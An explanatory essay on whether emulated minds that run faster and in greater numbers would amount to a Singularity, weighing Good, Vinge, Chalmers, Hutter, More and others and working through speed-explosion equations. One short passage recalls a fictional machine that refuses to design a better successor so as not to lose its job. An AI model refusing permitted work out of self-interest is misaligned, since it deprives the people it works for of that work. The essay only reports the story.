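# Would Uploaded Minds That Run Faster and in Greater Numbers Be a Singularity?

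## What is being asked, and what Good and Vinge meant

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run the model, which is called an emulation or upload. In the philosophical paper *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes emulation as a close simulation of the brain's internal processes, detailed enough to approximately reproduce the person's behavior. An emulation of a chemist would have the chemist's knowledge and habits, and would make the same mistakes.

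An emulation could differ from the biological original in three ways. It could be faster. If the hardware ran the model at, say, a thousand times the speed of a living brain, the emulation would live through a thousand years of subjective time in each calendar year. Emulations could also be more numerous, since anyone with enough hardware can copy a computer model. And an emulation could be upgraded, meaning altered so that it could understand or invent things the original person never could. Of the three changes, only an upgrade raises the quality of the mind. Speed and copies mostly take computing power, while an upgrade takes knowledge of how to improve a mind, which scanning a brain does not provide.

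If billions of emulations ran a thousand times faster than biological brains, but none was smarter than the person it came from, would that be a Singularity, an intelligence explosion, or only much more of the intelligence that already exists? The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "Singularity" in the 1990s. Neither was writing mainly about copied people, so applying their ideas to emulations takes some care.

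The question also assumes that emulation works, which some philosophers deny. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block allowed that one might, but argued that such a machine need not have a mind. Chalmers rejects these objections, and his argument about the singularity avoids Searle and Block's objection because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. That approach is reasonable here too, because the effect of a billion emulated engineers on the world would depend on what they design, whether or not they experience anything.

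### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is intellectual work too, so Good argued that such a machine could itself produce "even better machines". He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

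Chalmers spells out a step that Good left implicit. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better one than people can. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

This argument works only if the machines do what they are capable of. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as possible obstacles. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

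The reasoning also depends on people having designed the first machine's intelligence, but engineers would only copy an emulation's intelligence from a brain that evolution produced. An emulated engineer is exactly as good at designing minds as the original engineer was, so it does not follow that the emulation can design a mind better than its own. To start the loop, emulations would need something extra, perhaps time, colleagues or an upgrade.

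Good (1959) had earlier set a weaker condition in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture to IBM researchers. He asked only for a machine, perhaps costing $100 million, that was "good enough" to start designing an even better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" will clearly occur. The machine did not have to surpass anybody. Emulated engineers might well satisfy this version, if human engineers could ever build a better mind at all. A team sped up a thousandfold could do fifty years of work in under three weeks, leaving aside any physical experiments, which would not speed up with them. However, later writers quote Good's 1965 definition, which is much harder to apply.

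### Whether Good counted speed

Good's 1965 definition concerns what a machine can do, but he attached no time limit to it, which makes it hard to apply to a mind that is only faster. Suppose an emulated mathematician runs a thousand times faster than the original and proves in one working day what would have taken the original a year. The emulation far surpasses the original in output per day, but not in which theorems it could ever prove given unlimited time. An intermediate reading compares what each could prove in a lifetime. A mathematician with a thousand subjective years might finish work too long for any human career, without having a better mind at any moment along the way. Good's definition is compatible with all three readings.

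Good's definition also covers all the intellectual activities of any person, and a single emulation would struggle to satisfy that however fast it ran. Running a copy of a mediocre poet faster would produce more poems without making them better. A large population of emulations, copied from the best people in every field, would come closer to meeting the definition.

Good treated the speed of machines as an engineering matter. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and put their likely advantage in pulse speed over the brain at "say a million". But he noted that the cortex, which by his figures has about five billion neurons, does far more at once than any computer of the time. His reasoning seems to be roughly that one processor a million times faster than a neuron could do the work of a million neurons, which would still leave it short of the cortex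 by a factor of about five thousand. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of components working at the same time.

He thought it "just possible" that ultraparallel working would not be essential. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain presumably spends much of its activity on redundancy, and a machine with reliable parts might manage with far fewer operations. In the paper's conclusions, he dropped this qualification and wrote that the machine "will need to be ultraparallel".

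Good was comparing components and estimating how much hardware it would take to rival a brain, not discussing how to speed up a mind. An emulation would rival a brain because it copies one. With enough parallel hardware that had the millionfold speed advantage Good described, an emulated human mind might run up to a million times faster than a biological one. Good never considered whether such a mind would be ultraintelligent.

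Good came nearest to this question when he answered B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because having children is an easier way to get a human brain. Good agreed that a machine "capable only of ordinary intellectual attainments" would be uneconomical. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, would cost about a hundred billion dollars. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

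Good gave no argument for this strong claim about something very close to an emulation. Double the money might pay for a second copy, twice the speed, or a larger network, and only the larger network looks like a different sort of mind. Good may have been thinking of size, since he remarked elsewhere in the paper that whales have about three times as many neurons as people and that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. But this is a guess based on an aside that was probably a joke.

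### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The routes he listed were superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He did not list emulation. Vinge argued that progress would be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He called the event a singularity because people would have to discard their old models of the world when they reached it.

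Vinge distinguished his idea from an older one. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took von Neumann to mean normal progress. Vinge held that "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The distinction matters here because emulations without upgrades might produce such a glut.

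Vinge was less consistent elsewhere in the essay. He wrote that if progress in hardware levels off, there would never be "the intellectual runaway that is the essence of the Singularity", which makes Good's loop the essential feature. But his main analogy for the change is about speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating outcomes in their heads, and machines would run those simulations much faster still. An emulation with a thousandfold speed-up fits that analogy quite well. Even so, Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast, from a strong kind that exceeds the human mind in more than speed.

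Five years later the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate to clarify the idea. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good was invited, but he is not among the people Vinge answered. Vinge responded to the comments, and an open email discussion followed for two weeks in September 1998.

In his replies, Vinge reduced the concept to two points. The first is that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that once it exists, the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He told three commentators that nothing need become infinite, and agreed with one of them that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. Vinge (2005), in slides for a conference talk, explained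 the name by analogy. A singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, and in physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

Vinge retreated from unknowable to "less understandable" partly because of Hanson, who had argued that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he reserved "very credible" for the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. He also described a superhuman whose self-aware, deciding part is not much deeper than a person, and whose advantage is extraordinarily good intuition supplied by the parts beneath it. An upgraded emulation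 could conceivably be like this.

### Other meanings of the word

Many people have used "Singularity" to mean other things. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings and noted that Vinge's essay uses several of them. Three shorter classifications are more useful here. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one in his 1998 comments on Vinge. Eliezer Yudkowsky described three schools of thought in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chalmers distinguished a loose, a core and a strict sense. The three classifications overlap as follows.

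| What the word picks out | Bostrom's claims | Yudkowsky's schools | Chalmers's senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological change becomes extremely fast, or keeps accelerating | Verticality | Accelerating Change | Loose |
| Minds greater than human exist | Superintelligence | – | – |
| People cannot predict what follows | Unpredictability | Event Horizon | Loose |
| Minds build better minds, which build better ones again | – | Intelligence Explosion | Core |
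| Speed and intelligence go to infinity | – | – | Strict |

Bostrom's three claims can be true or false separately. Vinge cared least about verticality, which he called "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence in his reply to Bostrom. He also agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity, because tools and design problems would grow so complex that overall progress would level off. By that standard, emulations could remake the world's economy in a year without bringing about a Singularity.

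Yudkowsky gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim. He argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, out to 2099 is assuming that smarter-than-human minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up progress. He took the Event Horizon to be the original meaning of "singularity", and illustrated its strong form with the chess program Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it does. A sped-up copy of a human player doesn't raise that difficulty in the same form, because someone of equal strength could work out its moves, though only much later.

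Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the Intelligence Explosion school, and he borrowed a condition for such an explosion from nuclear chain reactions. Each improvement in intelligence has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is below one, the process dies out. This condition is stricter than any in Good's paper, where the explosion follows as soon as a machine can design better machines.

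Chalmers kept to the core sense throughout his paper and assumed that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. On this assumption, an emulation that differs from its original only in being faster is no more intelligent. Chalmers didn't argue for the assumption, so it can't settle the dispute with anyone who thinks that enough speed is a kind of intelligence. He also described a "speed explosion", a runaway increase in computing speed that could in principle happen without an intelligence explosion.

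*Against the singularity hypothesis* follows Eden and colleagues (2012) in dividing any singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. For emulations, much of the disagreement is about which quantity to choose. Speed and copying alone would sharply increase the total hours of human-level thought per calendar year, but they would not improve the quality of the best mind in existence.

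### Two tests

Good's and Vinge's ideas give two tests for any scenario involving emulations. A scenario passes Good's test if minds design better minds in a self-sustaining loop. "Better" must mean better in quality, because a loop in which emulations only build faster computers for themselves is the speed explosion. The minds that begin the loop need not be superhuman, as long as they can produce something better than themselves, and then something better again.

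A scenario passes Vinge's test if it contains greater-than-human intelligence whose progress people cannot follow. This might mean that people cannot keep up with the progress, or that they cannot understand it. A physicist sped up a thousandfold could complete a forty-year career in about two weeks. No biological colleague could keep up with the papers, although a patient one could understand any of them. Vinge's 1998 wording stresses progress that is qualitatively less understandable, which favours the stricter reading that people cannot understand it.

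The tests can give different results. A single machine that baffles everyone with its discoveries but never builds a successor passes Vinge's test and fails Good's. A loop that made minds slightly better each decade, slowly enough for people to study every step, would pass Good's test but fail Vinge's, at least in its early years. Emulations that are only fast and numerous fail Vinge's test if running faster does not make a mind greater than human. Vinge used a thought experiment about a dog to argue that it does not, or not in the way that matters.

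## The view that a faster human mind is not enough

### The fast dog

An emulation that is sped up but not otherwise improved has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Vinge found it hard to say precisely how strong superhumanity would differ, so he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast and consider whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give it any human insight.

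Vinge plainly expected the answer to be no. After a thousand subjective years the dog might know every smell in the neighbourhood, but it wouldn't have discovered arithmetic. If that is right, some minds cannot reach certain insights however long they run. Vinge's conclusion about people also requires that some possible minds surpass ours roughly as much as ours surpass dogs'. A sped-up human could then no more reach the level of those minds than the dog could reach ours. Most of the dispute is about this assumption, since critics reply that people, unlike dogs, can reason abstractly and keep written records.

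In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) gives the step some support. He notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more than just faster worms, even if nobody can pinpoint what the human advantage is. He sees no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale of intelligence, so he finds it plausible that much more intelligent beings could exist.

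But Hutter also describes how the step could fail. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and no player can be more intelligent at the game than someone who follows it, however powerful their computer. Chess has one too, although working it out in full isn't feasible. If general intelligence has a similar ceiling and people are already close to it, the minds above us could differ from us mainly in their speed and information. Hutter doubts that people are that close, but he says he can't rule it out.

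Vinge's original essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), contains an aside that he cut from the magazine version later that year. If someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind and then ran it fast, he wrote, "we might see something different". The rewired dog corresponds to an upgraded emulation, so Vinge did not mean his thought experiment to count against emulations in general. He also thought building up from human minds would probably be a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved".

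Other writers soon adopted the distinction. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ: superintelligence*, renamed the two kinds weak and strong superintelligence, and gave a sped-up upload as an example of the weak kind. He attributed to "some people" the view that no human brain could match a strong superintelligence at any speed, and warned that the distinction might not be at all clear-cut. A year earlier, he had asked whether a sped-up human brain would be a superintelligence, and whether a sped-up dog's brain would. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, answered yes if intelligence means computing power, and no if it means what he called smartness. A fast enough dog would be superintelligent under the first definition, which seems a good reason to reject that definition.

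Vinge had a second reason to doubt the value of extra time. He wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows can't live forever, because within a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. An emulation would reach that age within a few calendar years at a thousandfold speed-up, and in about a day at a millionfold speed-up. Elsewhere in the essay, he guessed that a human-equivalent mind running a million times faster than people would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of subjective years. He had no evidence for either figure, and none exists, since nobody has lived much beyond 120. An emulation's operators could replace a worn-out mind with a fresh copy of the original scan, but the copy would have to relearn whatever the old one had learned.

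In the 1998 debate that Hanson organised, Alexander Chislenko made the related point that more powerful hardware would not by itself produce better minds. Suppose engineers can now model the intelligence of a small insect, and in forty years they have a million times the memory and processing speed. He wrote that all they will get is a lot of very fast insects. Better minds would also require better design methods, which either slow humans or some automatic process of evolution would have to produce.

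Chislenko's example covers numbers as well as speed, because the extra memory holds the extra insects. But it is a weaker argument against emulations than it looks, because human engineers, unlike any number of insects, might be able to design minds. In Chislenko's story the engineers are held back by being slow, and emulations of them would not be slow.

### Vinge's verdict on uploading

Vinge gave his most direct opinion of emulations in September 1998, during the open discussion that followed the debate. Bostrom (1998) had argued in *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument*, on a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, that weak superintelligence would be enough for a singularity if advanced nanotechnology existed. In surviving posts from the Extropians email list (1998), Hanson explained that he had not answered Bostrom because Vinge "explicitly disavows" that analysis, and Hanson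 was trying to keep everyone on Vinge's concept.

Vinge at least partly disagreed. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge (1998) said he hadn't written off the upload scenario, though he allowed that Hanson might know his past statements better than he did. He thought uploading had a "special virtue" because it sidesteps most people's arguments that human-level machines are impossible. But in its "most conservative form", where only the clock rate goes up, he thought it gives only weak superhumanity. The uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", and even the effects of immortality would be "limited to the compass of the original blueprint". He added that "to the outside world", however, "a form of superhumanity would exist."

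Vinge did not say whether this would be a Singularity. He had reduced the idea to two points, and fast uploads might meet the first, since he was willing to call them a form of superhumanity. It is harder to see how they would meet the second, progress that is qualitatively less understandable, if they stay within the limits of a human blueprint. Uploading was also not among the four futures Vinge named as most likely. He ranked a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first, and no Singularity at all second, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

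Hanson conceded, replying "Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept in mind, but concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans arrive. This reading is a little unfair to Vinge's second point, but it explains why it is so hard to say whether uploading would be a Singularity. If a Singularity is whatever follows the arrival of superhumans, the answer depends on whether fast humans count as superhuman, and Vinge answered that differently for insiders and outsiders.

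Hutter examined the same contrast in more detail by imagining uploads living in a virtual world. If engineers speed up the uploads and their surroundings equally, the uploads cannot tell, because their thoughts and environment keep the same relative pace. If they have a window onto the real world, they see it slow down, and the people in it look slower "but not dumber". If engineers instead use the extra computing power to add inhabitants, each one is no more intelligent than before. The larger society would produce more inventions per calendar year, and one could regard it as a single superorganism that is getting smarter, as an ant colony seems smarter than an ant. Hutter doubts that this continues as the group grows, because he finds no clear link between the number of people making a decision and the intelligence of the result.

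People outside would see the uploads' activity speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record it and study the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and the virtual world might look like noise to them. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one.

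The slow-motion recording seems to be the best evidence that speed alone does not meet Vinge's test. Recordings of unaltered emulations would show human beings arguing and making mistakes, and a patient viewer could understand them with enough background study. A recording of strongly superhuman minds might stay baffling at any playback speed. However, if emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans, a viewer watching at a human pace could cover only a thousandth of what one emulation did. People living alongside emulations might not care much that they could understand them in principle.

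### What Chalmers settled by stipulation

Chalmers excludes fast emulations from the superhuman category by assumption. His argument for a singularity has three steps: human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human (AI+), and then AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Emulation is one of his main reasons for accepting the first step. To get from there to AI+, he relies on an "extendible" method, one that engineers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He says ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Emulation has a similar problem, because once the copy of a brain is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

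Chalmers concludes that emulation alone will not suffice for AI+ and that another path must supplement it. This conclusion depends on his assumption that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent. If speed counted as intelligence, emulation would be an extendible method, and about the easiest one to extend, because engineers would only need to buy faster computers.

The assumption helps distinguish runaway speed from runaway intelligence. Chalmers imagines machines that take two subjective years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. In calendar time, the generations last two years, one year, six months and so on, so both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years, unless physical limits intervene. Without the 10% gain in intelligence, the machines would speed up on the same schedule, but later designers would be no more intelligent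 than the first.

The assumption determines what to call a fast emulation, and it implies that a runaway increase in speed is not by itself an intelligence explosion. It leaves open how much a large population of fast emulations would accomplish and how soon they would find another path to AI+. Chalmers himself thinks that emulated brains on faster hardware or in large clusters might reach AI+ much sooner than people would.

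Chalmers's view that a faster human mind is not enough also fits awkwardly with his decision to measure intelligence by behaviour. In any test with a time limit, a fast mind behaves differently from a slow one and scores higher. To keep speed out of the measure, he would need tests without time limits, but most practical tasks have deadlines. He offers a version of his argument that replaces intelligence with any capacity that helps its owner create systems with more of that capacity. If that capacity is scientific ability, measured in discoveries per year, a speed-up would raise it directly.

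Hutter agrees with Chalmers that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion, but he thinks drawing a clear boundary between them is "non-trivial". A mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not has more time to think between events. It becomes more reflective, which Hutter regards as a key aspect of intelligence, and should make better decisions until it runs short of new information. More computing power helps only if the mind uses it well. Some programs keep improving as they get more of it, and others level off below the best possible result. Nobody knows which a human mind would do over thousands of subjective years, though the dog argument implicitly assumes that it would level off.

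In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers added that greater-than-human intelligence alone "falls short of a full singularity", because each generation must also create a more intelligent one. He noted that Vinge's own fiction has less of this recursion than one might expect. The requirement would exclude many emulation scenarios even if fast minds counted as superhuman.

### Two tensions in Vinge's position

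Vinge said that speed does not make a mind strongly superhuman, but he attributed rapid progress after the Singularity largely to machines that simulate outcomes faster than people can. When the philosopher Max More, another commentator in the 1998 debate, doubted that everything could change within weeks, Vinge referred him to his earlier reason for expecting a "superfast" transition. If faster simulation is enough to make progress superfast, weakly superhuman emulations would make superfast progress too.

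Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved, and he gave two historical objections on the Extropians email list. Progress accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while the speed of human brains stayed the same. Then computers became vastly faster in the twentieth century, without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, another list member, answered that the new simulations would also be larger and more detailed than anything a person can hold in mind, and that computers might have to pass some threshold of power before they made a difference. Hanson granted that faster processors would make a difference, but did not find it obvious that they would produce growth as rapid as Vinge described.

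Finney's answer helps Vinge a little, because a mind that can hold a larger model differs from ours in more than speed. Vinge could also point out that his analogy with natural selection starts with a change in kind. People adapted faster because they acquired an ability to ask "what if" that other animals have to a much smaller degree, not because natural selection sped up. Strong superhumanity might likewise involve some new ability that makes progress fast, but Vinge never said what it would be, and when he discussed the machines he mentioned only higher speed. He treated very rapid change as a side effect of superhuman intelligence, not its essence, so he could consistently accept that fast emulations would bring rapid change without superhuman intelligence.

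The other tension is in Vinge's description of strong superhumanity. He expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech. He asked what happens "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem. He called these "essential features of strong superhumanity and the Singularity". None of them is about deeper insight, which was the point of his dog example, and emulations would have versions of some of them without any upgrade.

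Copying is the clearest case. In another 1998 draft, Bostrom noted that uploads could reproduce extremely quickly by copying themselves, and could be spread over vast computer networks. A team of copies could grow to a thousand members for a difficult project and shrink afterwards. Bandwidth is less clear. Two emulations running a thousand times faster than people would exchange a thousand times as many words per calendar second, but they would experience the conversation at an ordinary pace. Merging is harder still, because combining the memories of two copies takes knowledge that a scan doesn't supply. Copying "pieces" of a self instead of the whole person also takes knowledge that a scan doesn't supply.

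In a 1996 essay attached to his replies in the debate, Vinge imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Very large minds would form in it to work on an extremely complex problem, then break up into smaller ones, "perhaps of merely human size". He compared this with business corporations, which merge and split while keeping most of their knowledge. Unaltered emulations could serve as the human-sized minds, but they would have to cooperate by talking, as employees do.

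Damien Sullivan, another commentator, thought that companies had already achieved most of this. He wrote on the Extropians email list that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that a chief executive makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of prior work by others. He thought direct links between minds would revolutionise life for individuals, but that not much would change above the human level. In his September message, Vinge recalled a similar view from an audience member at a 1982 conference, who figured that one gentle version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago.

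If flexible groups of human minds are enough for strong superhumanity, then emulations would have it from the start, and a company like Boeing already has it to some extent. Vinge can't have meant that. He more likely meant that the barriers between selves would weaken, so that a group could think as a single mind. Emulations would then need upgrades to qualify, and the distinction between weak and strong superhumanity would survive. But the distinction would be as much about how minds connect as about how deep any one of them is, and the dog example doesn't address how minds connect.

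### More's Surge

Max More accepted most of what Vinge said about fast minds but drew a more conservative conclusion. He agreed that speeding up human-level AI would easily produce weak superhumanity. He also repeated the point about the dog, which could not play chess, solve differential equations or direct a film however fast its mind ran. A very fast human mind would still have a limited imagination and a limited ability to handle long chains of reasoning. It would also need the cooperation of slower minds and have to wait for experimental results.

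More believed that a few such minds would make little difference to the world. He thought millions of them, working together on science, technology and better organisations, would bring "some impressively swift improvements" but no radical discontinuity, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

More also argued that even a true superintelligence would need money and allies, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He pointed out that businesses used computers for decades before productivity gains were apparent, because companies first had to reorganise around them. If he is right, upgraded emulations would also bring only a Surge. This argument would then be a reason to doubt Vinge's Singularity in general, without showing that quality of mind matters more than speed.

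His argument about research applies more specifically to fast minds. Human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, he wrote, and they haven't made anyone much smarter. One AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can do as well by dividing the work. He thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and that faster thinking would not make a major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

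This is convincing for a single fast mind, but much less so for the millions that More also considered. A million emulations at a thousandfold speed-up would do a billion years of work per calendar year, many times more than all the world's scientists, so no human community could match them by dividing up the tasks. More's centuries would also take less calendar time, since the emulations could do a hundred years of pure thought in a little over five weeks, although experiments would still run at their usual pace. More could still hold that they would make no fundamental progress on intelligence, but only by claiming that human minds can't have the missing ideas, however many work on them and for however long. Vinge's example of the dog makes that conceivable, but More gave no independent reason to believe it.

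## The view that speed and numbers are enough

Human brains have changed little in the past ten thousand years, yet people went from stone tools to computers in that time because there were more of them, they had more time, and each generation kept much of what earlier ones had learned. People who think that fast, numerous emulations would be enough for a Singularity can cite this record. Emulations would provide far more of all three, and the history gives no obvious reason to think that a better brain must come first.

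In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan said a "practical singularity" was possible, in which beings who think a thousand times faster than people "arise and swamp us all". He thought it neither inevitable nor entirely likely, but he was even more doubtful of a singularity caused by minds that understand things people can't. His "very vague thesis" was that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings can understand the same range of things. He granted that a more powerful mind might have advanced theorems wired into it and find them as obvious as people find counting. But he compared its advantage to that of a newer computer over an older one with less memory, not to that of a computer over a wristwatch.

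If Sullivan is right, no mind is superhuman in the strong sense Vinge meant, and the only advantages left are speed, memory and numbers. But Sullivan granted that some ideas might have more parts than a human memory can hold, and running emulations faster or making more copies would not enlarge any one emulation's memory.

### A billion person-years

At a thousandfold speed-up, one emulation lives through a thousand subjective years in a calendar year, so a million copies together live through a billion. If the world has about ten million researchers, the emulations would do as much research each year as the world now does in a century.

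This figure measures the amount of thinking done. The number of discoveries would rise in proportion only if the billionth year of thought were as productive as the first, which it may well not be.

Very different arrangements also produce the same number of person-years. A billion ordinary people thinking for one year, a million emulations thinking for a thousand years each, and a single emulation running a billion times faster for one year all come to a billion person-years. But the ordinary people could not finish any task that takes one mind more than a year of consecutive steps. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, gave a smaller example: ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, although both groups put in ten thousand person-years. This partly favours emulations, since a thousandfold speed-up gives each copy a thousand consecutive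 years of thinking in one calendar year, while a million copies at ordinary speed would have only one year each.

Person-years also leave out timing. Sandberg (2018) gives several reasons why faster work is valuable. It frees time for other things. It can let one event happen before another, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease before it turns serious. It can also produce a result soon enough to be useful, such as a weather forecast that would once have taken years to compute. Only the first reason is much like counting person-years. A population that spread its billion years of thought over a thousand calendar years would have the same total as a faster one, but would think too slowly to help with an epidemic next winter.

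The uploaded minds would also need hardware. Running a million minds at a thousand times normal speed takes roughly as much computing power as running a billion at normal speed. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, so these minds would need 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations per second. A faithful emulation could need much more, because a computer may have to do many operations to reproduce one of the brain's. Emulations could work on the hardware themselves, which leads to the idea of a speed explosion.

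### Engineers who run on their own chips

Suppose that computer engineers are emulations running on the computers they design, and that each doubling of computer speed takes them two subjective years. They start at human speed, so the first doubling takes two calendar years. Each new computer also speeds up the engineers, so each later doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before, as it did for Chalmers's self-improving machines. The intervals of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on add up to four years, because the time left until the four-year mark after each doubling equals the time that doubling took.

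Yudkowsky gave a compact version of this argument in a 1996 article, *Staring at the Singularity*, in which the engineers are human-level AI programs. Chalmers traces the reasoning back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and Hutter calls it "Solomonoff's law". Hutter also points out that if the argument works, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

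Nearly all the gain comes at the end of the four years. The engineers reach a thousandfold speed-up, after ten doublings, about a day and a half before the end, and a millionfold speed-up two minutes before it. By then they have experienced forty years of work, with one doubling every two years, so their careers have felt quite ordinary to them.

The physical side is much harder to believe. Once the engineers run a thousand times faster than people, the next doubling is due in 17 hours. In that time, someone has to design a better chip, equip a factory to make it, and move the population onto the new machines.

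Yudkowsky's 2008 essay lists the scenario's assumptions: robots and sensors speed up along with the computers, chip technology has not reached its physical limits, and the customers and investors run on the same chips as the engineers. He then contrasts two equations. For researchers who think at a constant speed, computing speed *s* grows with calendar time *t* as *s* = e^*t* in suitable units. For uploaded researchers, it grows with the subjective time *y* they have spent working. Since *y* passes at speed *s*, d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity at the finite time *C*.

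Past experience cannot show which equation is right about the causes of progress, because researchers have always lived one year per calendar year and Moore's law therefore fits both equally well. Yudkowsky preferred the second because progress presumably comes from people working on chips rather than from the passage of calendar time.

Yudkowsky also gave a way to check whether a feedback loop is strong. If today's human chip engineers had computers from ten years in the future, but not the knowledge of how to make them, he guessed that the next generation of chips might take seventeen months instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that modern chip design depends heavily on simulation, and Yudkowsky answered that a company could link many older machines together. By contrast, uploaded engineers running on chips six doublings ahead would work 64 times faster by the calendar. Long stalls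 would also matter less. If the uploads ran a thousand times faster than people and made no progress for ten subjective years, less than four days would pass in the outside world.

By 2008, Yudkowsky no longer relied on the 1996 argument, which had led him to predict a singularity by 2021. Chalmers notes that the article is now labeled "obsolete", and that Yudkowsky endorses neither the date nor the argument from hardware trends in his later work. On his website, Yudkowsky describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete, and says that his kind of Singularity "has little to do with Moore's Law". He called the story of the uploaded engineers "not the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to illustrate sustained feedback. He thought a story in which researchers only get faster leaves out the interesting part of an intelligence explosion.

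None of this shows that the series is wrong. Yudkowsky stopped using hardware trends to forecast when AI would arrive, and he came to care more about smarter minds than faster ones. The series starts only after human-level digital minds exist. It requires each doubling to keep taking two subjective years of work, and factories to keep up.

### Solomonoff's artificial researchers

Solomonoff's original argument is mainly about numbers. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in science and mathematics, followed by ten thousand duplicates, which he estimated was about the number of computer scientists. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years when only humans were working on it. An artificial community as large as the human one would double the workforce and cut the halving time to two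 years. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial researchers, who would make computing cheaper still.

He wrote this as two equations. Let *c* be the size of the research community, *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers, with *c* and *x* both starting at 1. The community grows at the rate *Rx*, spending multiplied by what the money buys. Computing power per dollar grows at a proportional rate of *Ac*, so twice as many researchers make it improve twice as fast. Four-year doubling at the start fixes *A* at about 0.173. Together the equations give

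d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

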